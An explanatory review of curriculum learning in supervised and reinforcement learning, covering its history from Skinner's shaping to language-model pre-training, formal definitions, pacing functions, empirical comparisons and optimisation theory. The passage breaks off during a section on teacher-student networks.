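# Curriculum learning in reinforcement learning: measuring difficulty, scheduling it, and training several agents

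## Curricula, and the reinforcement learning they are applied to

Curriculum learning trains a machine learning system on easy material first and harder material later. Training usually presents examples in random order. A curriculum replaces that with a planned order, in the hope that the system will learn faster, perform better after training, or sometimes learn something it could not have learned otherwise.

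People use curricula in both supervised learning and reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, a system learns from examples paired with the right answer, such as labeled photographs. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, and its only feedback is a reward when things go well. A curriculum for reinforcement learning usually consists of whole tasks, such as short mazes before long ones or weak opponents before strong ones.

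Wang, Chen and Zhu (2020) found in *A Survey on Curriculum Learning* that curricula help machines learn, but not always. To tell whether a curriculum helps in a given case, one has to compare it with random ordering and with training directly on the hard task, using the same total amount of training for each.

### From pigeons to neural networks

The idea is older in animal training than in computing. In 1943, in a Minneapolis flour mill, the psychologist B. F. Skinner and two students taught a pigeon to bowl by hand-controlling its rewards and rewarding closer and closer approximations to the behaviour they wanted. Skinner called the method shaping. According to Peterson, in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, the word first appeared in print in 1951, in an article that included instructions for training a dog. The trainer picks a horizontal line on the wall, rewards the dog whenever its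 head rises above it, and moves to a slightly higher line once that happens often. Skinner had apparently never tried this on a dog. A magazine challenged him to do it a year later, and within twenty minutes he had a Dalmatian leaping up a striped wall.

The first well-known curriculum for a learning machine dates from 1985. In *Training and Tracking in Robotics*, Selfridge, Sutton and Barto simulated a cart on a short track with a pole hinged to its top. The controller could only push the cart left or right with a fixed force, and its only feedback was a failure signal when the pole fell or the cart hit the end of the track. It counted as having learned the task once it kept the pole up for 10,000 time steps, a little over three minutes. On a 2-metre track, the controller failed more than 250 times on average before meeting this standard. When it learned first on a 4.8-metre track, then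 on tracks of 4, 3 and finally 2 metres, it failed 82 times in all.

The three researchers switched once from a light pole to a heavy one and, in a separate experiment, once from a full-sized pole to one with two-thirds of the length and mass. The only change they made in stages was shortening the track. Later accounts, including that of Wang and colleagues, instead describe this work as a gradual change from long, light poles to short, heavy ones.

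*Learning and development in neural networks* (Elman, 1993) is the usual starting point for curricula in supervised learning. Elman trained a small neural network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial, English-like language. Some sentences were simple, and others had clauses nested inside clauses, as in "dogs see boys who cats who mary feeds chase". When Elman trained the network on the full language from the start, it failed, even on its training sentences. It learned when Elman split training into five phases, starting with 10,000 simple sentences and replacing another quarter of them with complex ones in each later phase, until all were complex. It also learned from the full language throughout when Elman limited its memory, wiping it every three or four words at first and then less and less often. Elman called the principle "starting small".

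Elman's result did not hold up well. Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, trained similar networks on six versions of a similar language, with twenty runs for each version and ordering. Every run made 26 passes through the data, whether or not the simple sentences came first. The networks learned quite readily when trained on the full language from the start. Starting with simple sentences did not give a better result in any of the six versions, and it gave a worse one overall. Rohde and Plaut had searched widely for good training settings, and theirs were very different from Elman's. For instance, their initial connection strengths ranged up to 1 in size, while Elman's stayed below 0.001. It is quite possible that Elman's network needed a curriculum mainly because its training on the full language was badly set up. The same may be true of other systems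 that reportedly "could not learn without a curriculum".

### A definition, and ten examples to try it on

The name and the formal definition come from Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, who also reported gains on simple images and on text. Write z for a single training example and P(z) for the target distribution, meaning the mix of examples the system should finally master. At training step t, each example carries a weight W_t(z) between 0 and 1. The system then trains on the distribution

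Q_t(z) ∝ W_t(z) P(z).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so we multiply each example's probability by its weight and then rescale the results to add up to 1. A sequence of such distributions, from the first step to the last step T, is a curriculum if it meets three conditions.

1. Entropy rises: H(Q_t) < H(Q_{t+1}). Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so the training data must become more varied.
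2. No weight ever falls: W_t(z) ≤ W_{t+1}(z) for every example.
3. The last distribution is the target: Q_T(z) = P(z).

Take a dataset of ten examples, numbered from the easiest (1) to the hardest (10), all equally likely under P. A three-step curriculum could go like this:

| Step | Examples with weight 1 (the rest have 0) | Probability of each | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 1/2 | 1.00 bit |
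| 2 | 1 to 5 | 1/5 | 2.32 bits |
| 3 | 1 to 10 | 1/10 | 3.32 bits |

Entropy rises at each step because the system draws from a bigger pool. If step 2 had used only examples 3 and 4, the entropy would have stayed at 1 bit and the first condition would have failed. The second condition means that an example is never removed after it is added. Example 1 keeps its weight of 1 throughout, although its probability drops from a half to a tenth as other examples are added. Replacing examples 1 and 2 with examples 3, 4 and 5 would satisfy the first condition, because three examples are more varied than two, but would break the second. The third condition rules out stopping early, say at example 8, or finishing on the hard examples alone.

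Difficulty is not part of this definition. A curriculum that starts with examples 9 and 10 and adds the easier ones step by step still meets all three conditions. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged this, leaving the meaning of "easy" to whoever designs the curriculum and noting that some curricula may be useless for some tasks.

### The difficulty measurer and the training scheduler

The designer then has two decisions to make, and Wang and colleagues built their survey around them. The difficulty measurer scores how hard each example or task is, and the training scheduler sets which difficulties to train on at each moment. Other authors call them the scoring function and the pacing function. In Skinner's recipe for training a dog, the height of the line on the wall measures difficulty, and "raise it once the dog clears it often" is the schedule.

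For text, a common measurer is sentence length. A simple scheduler is linear: begin with the easiest 40% of the data and add 5 percentage points after each epoch, an epoch being one pass through the data currently in use. In general, the share of the data open to the system after t epochs is

λ(t) = min(1, λ₀ + t(1 − λ₀)/T_grow),

where λ₀ is the share at the start and T_grow is the number of epochs until everything is in. Here λ₀ is 0.4 and T_grow is 12. With the ten examples above, the system would begin with four of them, have five after two epochs, and have all ten after twelve.

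Schedulers can also change the training data in discrete steps. Baby Step sorts the data into buckets by difficulty and merges in the next bucket after a fixed number of epochs, or once the system stops improving on the current data. One-Pass instead discards the old bucket each time, so it breaks the second and third conditions. Wang and colleagues report that fewer people use One-Pass, probably because it does worse on many tasks, and they suspect that the system forgets the early material.

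The survey calls a curriculum predefined when a person fixes both rules in advance, and automatic when an algorithm learns at least one of them from data. Predefined curricula have three problems. What looks easy to a person may not be easy for a neural network, a fixed schedule doesn't adjust to the learner's progress, and the best known way to find a good pair of rules is to try many. Some automatic methods have settled on going from hard to easy. To include these, the survey also offers a looser definition that drops all three conditions and accepts any planned sequence of reweightings. An even looser definition also allows changes to the learner itself, which would cover Elman's growing memory.

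### An agent in a maze

A maze can illustrate most of the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. The learner, called the agent, starts at the entrance and must find the exit. On the way are ten junctions, each with three passages. One passage leads towards the exit, and the other two are dead ends. Each attempt, called an episode, ends when the agent gets out or hits a dead end.

At each step the agent is in some state (here, its position in the maze) and chooses an action (here, a passage). Its policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. An untrained agent's policy is close to random guessing, and training changes it. The environment returns a reward after each action. In this maze the reward is 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for everything else. The return is the total reward over an episode, and the agent's goal is a policy with the highest expected return.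 Many algorithms also discount rewards, counting later ones for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the reward for reaching an exit fifty steps away counts as about 0.6.

The value function v_π(s) is the agent's expected return from state s when it follows policy π. Without discounting, the return in this maze is either 1 or 0, so the value of a position is the agent's chance of escaping from there. Many agents learn an estimate of this function alongside the policy and use it to judge whether an action turned out better or worse than expected.

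The maze has a sparse reward, meaning the agent gets nothing until it reaches the exit. A random agent picks the right passage at one junction with probability 1/3, and at all ten in a row with probability (1/3)^10, or 1 in 59,049. After 10,000 episodes, the odds are about five to one that it has never reached the exit. In that case, every return so far has been 0. A learning algorithm makes actions more likely when better returns follow them, but here every action has had the same return, so the agent can't learn anything from the rewards.

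In reinforcement learning, the policy determines which data the agent collects. In a maze, an agent that never takes the right passage at the third junction collects no experience of the fourth. In supervised learning, the training examples are available however badly the system performs. Even an image classifier that performs badly is given the correct label for every training photograph, so a curriculum changes only when the classifier sees each one.

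If the designer instead starts the agent at the last junction, a random guess gets it out one time in three, and it soon learns which passage to take. When the designer then moves the start back one junction, the chance is again about one in three, because the agent already knows the rest of the way. The adjustable settings that turn one environment into many tasks are called the context. Here the context is the starting point, but it could also include the map and the number of junctions. The original maze, with its start at the entrance, is the target task, the one on which final performance counts.

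Current work still uses contexts to set up the problem. In *Curriculum reinforcement learning with measurable task representation learning* (2026), the algorithm starts with a source distribution over contexts and shifts it towards a target context during training. In each round, it draws a task from this shifting distribution with a fixed probability, and otherwise draws one uniformly from all the contexts. It also periodically tests the agent on the target task.

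A curriculum is one of several answers to sparse reward. *CCL* (2025), a paper on teams of agents, lists two others: reward shaping, which pays the agent extra for signs of progress, and intrinsic motivation, which generates rewards from within the agent, for example for reaching unfamiliar states. Both make the reward less sparse. A curriculum leaves the reward as it is and changes the task until the agent can earn some. (Skinner's shaping, confusingly, moved the bar for the reward, so it has something of both.)

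### What changes when the material is a task

Selfridge and colleagues had already remarked that their sequences consisted of entire problems to solve, unlike the ordered examples of supervised learning. Bengio's definition fits such sequences poorly. An agent usually trains on one task at a time and leaves it behind when it moves on, so weights fall as well as rise, and the last stage may be a single task. Wang and colleagues accordingly say that most curricula in reinforcement learning relax the definition's second and third conditions and keep the first, which requires entropy to increase. But a distribution over a single task always has zero entropy, so a curriculum that trains on one task at a time fails the first condition too and keeps only the informal idea of rising difficulty.

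Narvekar, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, define a curriculum for reinforcement learning as a graph. Each node holds some experience to train on, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first is used before the second. Every path ends at the target task, and the arrows may not form a loop. In the most common case, the graph is just a list of tasks, m₁, m₂ and so on, with the target task last. *Automating Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning using a Skill-Based Bayesian Network* (2025) also uses a list of tasks, but calls the ban on loops a very strong assumption, which its own curriculum does not meet.

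Narvekar and colleagues divide curriculum learning into three parts: generating the intermediate tasks, sequencing them, and transferring what the agent learned in one task to the next. The difficulty measurer and the training scheduler both belong to sequencing. The other two parts hardly come up in supervised learning, where the examples already exist and one model keeps training. In reinforcement learning, problems with either can make the curriculum fail. Suppose the correct passage in every easy maze is on the left. The agent learns to turn left, carries the habit into the hard maze, and collects experience only from left-hand passages. It may well do worse than an agent with no earlier training, an outcome known as negative transfer. Narvekar and colleagues see the main difficulty in sequencing as finding an order in which the policy learned so far will gather useful experience in later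 tasks.

### Measuring the benefit, and paying for it

Narvekar and colleagues borrow several measures from research on transfer to compare an agent trained through a curriculum with one trained on the target task from the start. Jumpstart is how much better the curriculum-trained agent performs when it begins the target task. Time to threshold is how long each agent takes to reach a fixed level of performance. Asymptotic performance is the level at which each agent settles. Total reward is the amount each agent collects during training up to a fixed stopping point.

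These measures can disagree, and how far they favour the curriculum depends on whether they count training on the easier tasks. The survey calls it weak transfer when only training on the target task counts, and strong transfer when all training counts. Under strong transfer, the curriculum has to save enough training on the target task to make up for the time spent on the easier ones. The pole-balancing experiments of 1985 show how much this choice matters. The numbers are average failures before the controller succeeded.

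| Harder task | Trained on it directly | On the harder task, after easier ones | Easier tasks included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole ten times as heavy | 86 | 20 | 88 |
| Pole with two-thirds of the length and mass | 119 | 6 | 73 |
| Track of 2 metres, down from 4.8 | over 250 | 5 | 82 |

Under weak transfer, which leaves out the training spent on earlier tasks, all three curricula appear to save a lot of training. When that earlier training is counted, the heavy-pole curriculum saves nothing, though the other two still show savings. Selfridge and colleagues concluded from the heavy pole that starting from an earlier solution is clearly more efficient. That is true for someone who already has a controller for the light pole, but someone who needs only a heavy-pole controller would do just as well to train on the heavy pole from the start.

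The measured benefit of a curriculum also depends on the unit. Each stage ended with a successful run of 10,000 steps, which a count of failures leaves out. The shrinking track needed four such runs and direct training needed one, so that curriculum's advantage would probably look smaller in time steps. More recent work tends to count steps in the environment. *A Simple Approach to Continual Learning by Transferring Skill Parameters* (2021) added up the steps needed to solve all ten robot manipulation tasks in Meta-World MT10. The best curriculum matched or beat training from scratch when the required success rate was between 80% and 95%. That is a respectable result under such a strict count, but much more modest than those in the middle column of the table above.

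Designing the curriculum also takes work and computation. In the Meta-World case, choosing the order relied on training runs that measured how much training it took to move from one skill to another. When a person designs the curriculum, it takes hours of work and knowledge of the problem, which are hard to quantify. Narvekar and colleagues found that most studies treat this effort as already spent and leave it out. That is sometimes reasonable. If the easy tasks use a simulator that is cheap to run and the target task uses a real robot that can break, a few million extra simulated steps matter little. For automatic curricula, part of the effort is computing time, and *CCL* still lists the computation required, along with the lack of good evaluation metrics, among the method's open problems.

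If the directly trained agent has levelled off, more training would not have helped it, so a curriculum that reaches higher final performance is better however much training it required. Narvekar and colleagues reason this way, and they are right as long as the agent really has levelled off. That is hard to know when the reward is sparse. The maze agent's learning curve is still flat after 10,000 episodes because the agent has not yet found the exit.

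A curriculum adds easier material and also puts the material in order, so even a fair comparison with direct training doesn't show whether the order matters. An agent that trains on short and long mazes may beat one that trains only on long mazes simply because short mazes are useful practice, in any order. Testing the effect of order requires a third learner that gets the same mixture shuffled. Bengio and colleagues ran a control of this kind in one of their image experiments, after noticing that the curriculum had shown the network more examples in total. The network that trained on the easy and target images shuffled together still did significantly worse than the one that had the easy images first.

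## What ordering by difficulty achieves in supervised learning

Shuffled controls like the one Bengio and colleagues ran are easy to repeat in supervised learning, where changing the order only means sorting the data. In *When Do Curricula Work?*, Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020) trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to compare orders. They found that going from easy to hard helped when training was very short or many labels were wrong, but not when the labels were clean and training lasted the usual time.

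### One curriculum, step by step

Wu and colleagues build a curriculum for a neural network that learns from 50,000 labelled photographs. The network trains for 39,100 steps on 128 photographs per step, which in ordinary training comes to 100 passes through the data.

1. Score every photograph for difficulty.
2. Sort the photographs from easiest to hardest.
3. Choose a pacing function g(t), which sets how many photographs are available at step t.
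4. At each step, draw 128 photographs at random from the g(t) easiest and update the network on them.

Two numbers fix the pacing function once we have chosen its shape. The starting fraction b is the share of the data available at the first step. The full-data point a is the fraction of training that passes before all the data is available. The linear version is the linear scheduler described earlier, with b as the starting share λ₀ and the fraction a of all training steps as T_grow. With b = 0.2 and a = 0.8, it gives:

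| Step | Photographs available | Chance of drawing the easiest one at that step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1.28% |
| 15,640 | 30,000 | 0.43% |
| 31,280 | 50,000 | 0.26% |
| 39,100 | 50,000 | 0.26% |

This curriculum changes how often the network trains on each photograph, as well as the order. With or without it, the network trains on about five million photographs, counting repeats. Ordinary training shows each photograph about 100 times. Under the curriculum, the easiest photographs appear about 181 times each and the hardest about 20 times, because those are available only for the last 7,820 steps.

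A step function with the same settings would instead keep the network on the easiest 10,000 photographs until step 31,280 and then add the other 40,000 at once. The full-data point can lie beyond the end of training. With a = 1.6, the linear function reaches only 35,000 photographs by the last step, so the network never trains on the hardest 15,000. This breaks the third condition of Bengio's definition, which requires training to finish on the full target distribution.

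### Where the scores come from

Wu and colleagues tried three kinds of difficulty score. The simplest is a reference network's loss, which measures how far its prediction is from the right answer. They trained the network on the data in the ordinary way and recorded its loss on each photograph. The second score is the first epoch from which the reference network always classifies the photograph correctly. If the network is right at epoch 3, wrong at epoch 6 and right from epoch 7 onwards, the score is 7.

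The third is the consistency score, which is how reliably networks classify a photograph that was not in their training data. Photographs with high scores count as easy. To estimate the score, Wu and colleagues split the data into four parts, trained a new network on three of them and tested it on the fourth.

The three kinds of score ranked photographs in much the same order, except for the loss of one reference network after 200 epochs, which had a rank correlation of at most 0.10 with any other score. Wu and colleagues suspect that the network had memorised its training photographs, which would leave almost no loss on any of them. Anyone using loss to measure difficulty therefore has to record it before the network memorises the photographs. Wu and colleagues used the consistency score for their main experiments.

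All these scores require training at least one other network first. Self-paced learning, which Kumar, Packer and Koller introduced in 2010, avoids this cost by using the current loss of the network that is being trained. Each example i has a loss L_i and a weight v_i between 0 and 1. Training looks for the network and the weights that together minimise

Σ v_i L_i − λ Σ v_i,

where λ is a threshold. Each example contributes v_i(L_i − λ) to the total. If its loss is below λ, this contribution is negative, and a weight of 1 makes the total as small as possible. If its loss is above λ, the best weight is 0. The algorithm alternates between updating the network on the examples with weight 1 and recomputing the weights. Suppose four examples have losses of 0.1, 0.4, 0.9 and 2.5. A threshold of 0.5 lets in the first two, and raising it to 1 lets in the third. The fourth has to wait until the threshold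 passes 2.5 or the network gets better at it.

Meng, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Psychology-based Unified Dynamic Framework for Curriculum Learning*, point out that a person still has to decide in advance how the threshold rises, and that the losses are unreliable early in training, when the network has learned very little. This is a problem because a curriculum leaves out the most data at the start. Christopoulou, Lampouras and Iacobacci (2022), in *Training Dynamics for Curriculum Learning*, note that the loss also changes quickly during training, so later researchers returned to scores computed before training. One score that Christopoulou and colleagues use is the probability an earlier copy of the model gave to the correct label, averaged over that copy's whole training.

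### 180 pacing functions in three orders

Wu and colleagues tested 180 pacing functions, combining six shapes with five values of b and six of a. They ran each one with the examples easiest first, hardest first (an anti-curriculum) and in random order. They repeated every combination with three random seeds on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. For training, they used 45,000 photographs and set aside another 5,000 for choosing the best settings, so 100 passes took 35,200 steps.

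The random order is the most useful part of the design. Unlike ordinary training, it keeps the pacing function, so the network starts with a small set of photographs that grows on the same schedule as in the curriculum, but chance decides which photographs come in early. In the worked example, the network would still see some photographs about 181 times and others about 20, regardless of their difficulty. If the curriculum beats the random order, the advantage must come from which photographs came first. Any advantage of the random order over ordinary training must come from the growing dataset, since difficulty played no part.

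The best of 180 pacing functions will look good partly by luck, even if none of them has any effect. To give ordinary training as many chances at a lucky result, Wu and colleagues ran it 540 times, divided the runs into 180 groups of three, and used the average accuracy of the best group as the baseline.

At 35,200 steps, many pacing functions in all three orders beat the average of the ordinary runs, but none significantly beat the baseline that allowed for luck. The order made no visible difference either, and the best average result on CIFAR-10 came from a random order.

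The easy-first curriculum still gave no gain when training was shortened to 17,600 steps (50 passes), but it beat ordinary training at 1,760 steps (five passes) and by a larger margin at 352 steps (one pass). Hard-first order did not help at either of the two shorter lengths. At 352 steps, the random order with a growing dataset also consistently beat ordinary training, so part of the curriculum's gain there probably came from repeating a small set of photographs, whatever their difficulty.

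To test noisy labels, Wu and colleagues scrambled 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the labels in CIFAR-100, recomputed the scores and went back to training for 35,200 steps. The easy-first curriculum did best by a large margin at every noise level. The pattern was the same on larger photographs of food. The curriculum didn't help in full-length training, but it did help in runs of five passes through the data and on a bigger collection with noisy labels, though they used only one seed for that collection. All of these experiments were in image classification, and Wu and colleagues warn against applying the conclusions to very different tasks.

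### When the hard examples are wrong

The noise result fits an older explanation of why curricula help, which is that they keep the learner away from bad data. Wang and colleagues call this denoising. Their other reason for using a curriculum is guiding, which means leading the learner through easier problems towards a solution it would otherwise miss. Theories of why order matters mostly concern guiding.

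If someone has labelled a photograph of a cat "truck", networks trained on the other photographs will call it a cat, so its consistency score is low and it counts as very hard. The difficulty measure has in effect detected a labelling error. Wang and colleagues describe a more precise theory by Gong and others, which assumes that the training data and the target data, which the system will finally face, share a dense core of typical, confidently labelled examples, and that the training data also has a heavy tail of noisy ones. Under these assumptions, training on the easy examples first approximates training on the target data.

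This is a good argument for starting with the core, but not for adding the tail later. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that one shouldn't add it. With 20% and with 60% of the labels scrambled, the best pacing functions left out the noisy data throughout training. At those noise levels the curriculum was working as a filter, which doesn't require a schedule.

Filtering out hard examples risks removing correct ones that are merely unusual. *Dual-Criterion Curriculum Learning* (Abel, Campagne and colleagues, 2026) discusses scores based on density, which count an example as easy if many others resemble it. Noisy images and rare ones both tend to fall in sparse regions, so density alone cannot separate a mislabelled cat from a correctly labelled cat of an unusual breed. The paper combines density with loss and reports better time-series forecasts than with loss alone.

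### Pre-training language models

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. It usually reads each text only once, and much of the text is of poor quality. Wu and colleagues designed their short runs and scrambled labels to imitate these conditions, so their results suggest that curricula should help in pre-training.

Ordering text by difficulty helps language models to some extent. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 models on text sorted by length, variety of vocabulary, readability and three other measures. In their first experiment, models with half a billion parameters read 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Five of the six orderings beat shuffled text for roughly the first 4 billion tokens, after which the lead narrowed or disappeared. Across all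 their schedules, Zhang and colleagues report reaching the baseline's performance in 18–45% fewer steps. The 45% figure is for reaching 99.5% of the baseline's best score, and the largest saving they describe for matching that score fully is about 42%.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether sorting helped only by filtering out some of the text. They took the text that a model had read before its best point, shuffled it and trained a new model on it. This model beat the one trained on ordinary shuffled text, but not the one that had read the same text in order. Part of the gain therefore came from filtering and the rest from order, unlike in Wu and colleagues' full-length runs, where order made no difference. Sorting by perplexity, a measure of how badly another language model predicts a text, gave strong early gains and then a drop. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the least predictable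 texts, which came last, were often noise.

Their most practical result came from using the curriculum only as a warm-up. With text sorted by variety of vocabulary, a model trained on all 10 billion sorted tokens and then on 10 billion shuffled ones finished 2.6% ahead of the baseline. The lead was 3.5% when the model switched to shuffled text at its best point, before the sorted text ran out. In a longer run of 100 billion tokens, the gain was about 3.1%.

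Zhang and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, and this turns out to matter a great deal. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η_t g_t,

where θ_t stands for the parameters, g_t for the gradient computed from the current examples, and η_t for the learning rate. Most training runs shrink η_t towards zero, which averages out noise but also means that the last examples hardly change the model. A curriculum puts its chosen material exactly there.

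Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, tested this on models with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens. They sorted text by quality instead of difficulty, with the best text last. At a constant learning rate, sorted text clearly beat shuffled text. The advantage shrank as the decay lasted longer or ended at a lower rate. When they let the rate fall only moderately and averaged the last few saved versions of the model, models trained on sorted text scored 1.64% higher on average than models trained on shuffled text with the usual decay. This comparison is fairer than the one Zhang and colleagues made at a constant rate, because shuffled training does best when the rate decays almost to zero.

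The finding also casts some doubt on the null result for images. Wu and colleagues used a cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate smoothly to zero. In the worked example, the hardest photographs are added at step 31,280, when a cosine schedule has already lowered the rate to less than a tenth of its peak. An easy-first curriculum might do better if the learning rate stayed high for longer, though the same change could make ordinary training worse.

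Work from 2026 confirms that the data schedule and the learning rate schedule interact. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) reports more than 250 runs that added a fixed amount of mathematical text to the later part of training. Mixing the mathematics with web text from early in this part worked better when the learning rate decayed throughout it, while saving all the mathematics for the end worked better at a constant rate. The best results came from keeping the rate high when the mathematics was introduced and lowering it only near the end. In a smaller comparison, *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a gain from adding curated text in the last 10% of training when the rate had stayed constant until then, and a slight loss under a cosine schedule. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025)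 shows that the best place for good data can be well before the end when the rate drops in steps, and offers a way to predict where.

The effect of ordering also depends on model size. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of the same text. They either shuffled the text or sorted it by the age at which people learn its words, by word frequency or by the variety of its verbs. In the smaller models, training on shuffled text became unstable late on and the loss got worse, while both problems were milder with sorted text. Sorting by verb variety also improved accuracy late in training, but this advantage disappeared when the order was reversed. The differences in stability had mostly gone by 410 million parameters, and Elgaar and Amiri do not count their 1-billion-parameter runs as evidence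 of a lasting benefit.

Their orderings also changed the subject matter over the course of training. Sorting by word frequency put more computer code early and more general web text late, and the resulting models did about 14 percentage points worse on one kind of grammar question than models trained on shuffled data. Because difficulty and topic changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

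A better difficulty measurer may help more than any of these schedules. In *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025) sorted text by its estimated influence on the model's output and beat random order by more than 10 percentage points on benchmarks. This gain is far larger than the others here, but it comes from training on limited data, so it may not carry over to large models.

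### Fine-tuning, and putting hard examples first

After pre-training, developers often fine-tune a language model on a smaller set of problems with worked solutions. This differs from training by reward, where the model has to find solutions itself. *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (Ding and Ye, 2026) compared fine-tuning schedules with the same training budget. "Mixed" below means an easy-to-hard curriculum in which random examples replace half of each stage. The numbers are the share of test problems solved.

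| Task | Easy to hard | Mixed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 0.205 | 0.190 | 0.164 |
| School-style mathematics | 0.350 | 0.390 | 0.353 |
| Programming | 0.580 | 0.582 | 0.607 |

Each of these schedules did best on one of the three tasks. Ding and Ye attribute the difference to forgetting, since the last stage of their pure curriculum contains only the hardest problems. In Sudoku, training on hard puzzles also improved the model on easy ones, so the model forgot little. In the other two tasks this transfer was much weaker, and the model needed to keep practising the easier problems. A schedule that measured the transfer and used it to adjust the mixture beat them all on every task, with scores of 0.231, 0.428 and 0.619.

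Anti-curricula, which did not help in Wu and colleagues' experiments, look better in some of this work. In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on the same 20,000 mathematics problems in different orders. When they sorted the problems by number of reasoning steps, one model, Llama 3.1 8B, solved 70.9% of school word problems in a test set after hard-first training, 62.5% after shuffled training and 60.4% after easy-first training. On a harder test, another model, Gemma 3 4B, did best after easy-first training, scoring 25.8%, compared with 21.7% after shuffled training and 19.5% after hard-first training.

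Jia and colleagues conclude that the best direction depends on the model, the task and the difficulty measurer. That may be right, but some of the variation is probably chance. Each test had 512 problems, which gives every score a standard error of about two percentage points, and Jia and colleagues compared dozens of scores with a few shuffled baselines. Wu and colleagues had allowed for this kind of luck. The 8-point gain for Llama is hard to dismiss as noise, but many of the smaller differences could easily be noise.

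A curriculum could also make training more dependable without raising the best result. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) describes training models in five stages to write code for neural networks. Random ordering matched or beat the curriculum's best score at three of the five stages, but its results varied more from epoch to epoch, and after one epoch all fifteen of the model's attempts failed. This was a single run with one seed, so the evidence is only suggestive.

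Most of these comparisons test a model on the kind of data it trained on, so they could miss a benefit for generalisation. Christopoulou and colleagues trained models to recognise paraphrases, then tested them on new examples from the same dataset and on paraphrases from Twitter. The curriculum that did best on the original dataset scored 94.0% there, against 93.8% for random order, and 81.3% on Twitter, against 72.2%. However, the random-order result on Twitter varied by more than five points between seeds, and the three other curricula scored only between 72.0% and 75.2% there.

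## How an easy task can make a hard one learnable

In supervised learning, ordering examples by difficulty mostly saves time. In reinforcement learning, people hope it will also let an agent learn a task it could not otherwise learn at all. Three explanations are common. Easy tasks might steer training away from poor solutions, bring a rare reward within reach, or teach skills that the hard task also needs. The case for the second explanation is by far the strongest.

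### Smoothing the problem

We can picture the loss as a landscape, with one point for every setting of the parameters. Training moves downhill and may stop in a local optimum, a valley that isn't the deepest one. Continuation methods try to avoid this by finding the lowest point of a heavily blurred version of the landscape, then gradually sharpening the landscape and following the lowest point as it moves. Bengio and colleagues proposed that curricula work in the same way. Wang and colleagues repeat this in their survey and add that the valleys found this way generalise better.

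The usual method, which *Probabilistic Gaussian Homotopy* (2026) summarises, replaces the loss f with its average over random nearby points:

F_σ(x) = E[f(x + σz)],

where z is noise from a standard normal distribution and σ sets the amount of blurring. *Gaussian smoothing gradient descent for minimizing functions (GSmoothGD)* (2023) illustrates this with f(x) = x⁴ − 2x² + cos(2πx). This function has two deep valleys, at about x = ±0.54, and two shallower ones at about ±1.37. Going downhill from x = 2 in small steps leads to the shallow valley at 1.37. With σ above about 0.6, however, the blurred function is a single bowl with its lowest point at 0. As σ shrinks, that point moves to one side and ends up in one of the deep valleys.

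It is easy to build a case where the same procedure fails. Take a wide, shallow well at x = 0 and a narrow well at x = 5 that is twice as deep:

f(x) = −exp(−x²/2) − 2 exp(−50(x − 5)²).

Blurring flattens the narrow well much more than the wide one.

| σ | Depth of the wide well | Depth of the narrow well |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

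At σ = 2 the blurred function has only one low point, close to 0. If we follow it while reducing σ, we end in the wide, shallow well, at a depth of 1. Ordinary descent from x = 4.9 would have reached the deep well, but continuation from the same start ends in the shallow one.

*On Graduated Optimization for Stochastic Non-Convex Problems* (Hazan, Levy and Shalev-Shwartz, 2015) gives conditions that rule this out. Its algorithm averages the loss over a ball of radius δ and halves δ at each stage. Each halving must move the lowest point of the averaged loss by at most δ/2, and within a distance of 3δ from that point the averaged loss must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl. If both conditions hold, the algorithm gets within ε of the global minimum in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. The two wells violate the first condition, because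 the lowest point jumps from 0 to 5 when σ drops below about 0.18.

*Single Loop Gaussian Homotopy Method for Non-convex Optimization* (2022) points out that there is no obvious way to check these conditions efficiently for a real problem. *Probabilistic Smoothing with Ratio-Monotone Transforms for Global Optimization* (2026) credits a 2025 method by Xu with the first global guarantee for Gaussian smoothing. That method transforms the loss before blurring it and does not gradually decrease σ, so the guarantee is little evidence for moving gradually from easy to hard.

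A curriculum is also only loosely a continuation method, because it trains on a different loss, computed on easier examples, rather than averaging the target loss over nearby parameters. The best parameters for that loss may be far from the best ones for the target. Continuation is a reasonable explanation of how a curriculum could avoid a local optimum, but it doesn't guarantee that a curriculum will.

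### Faster learning with the same end point

*An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe, 2021) calculates exactly what a curriculum does in a very simple model. A one-layer "student" network learns to reproduce the answers of a "teacher" network that ignores half of its inputs. The irrelevant inputs are all zero in the easy examples and vary as much as the relevant inputs in the hard ones.

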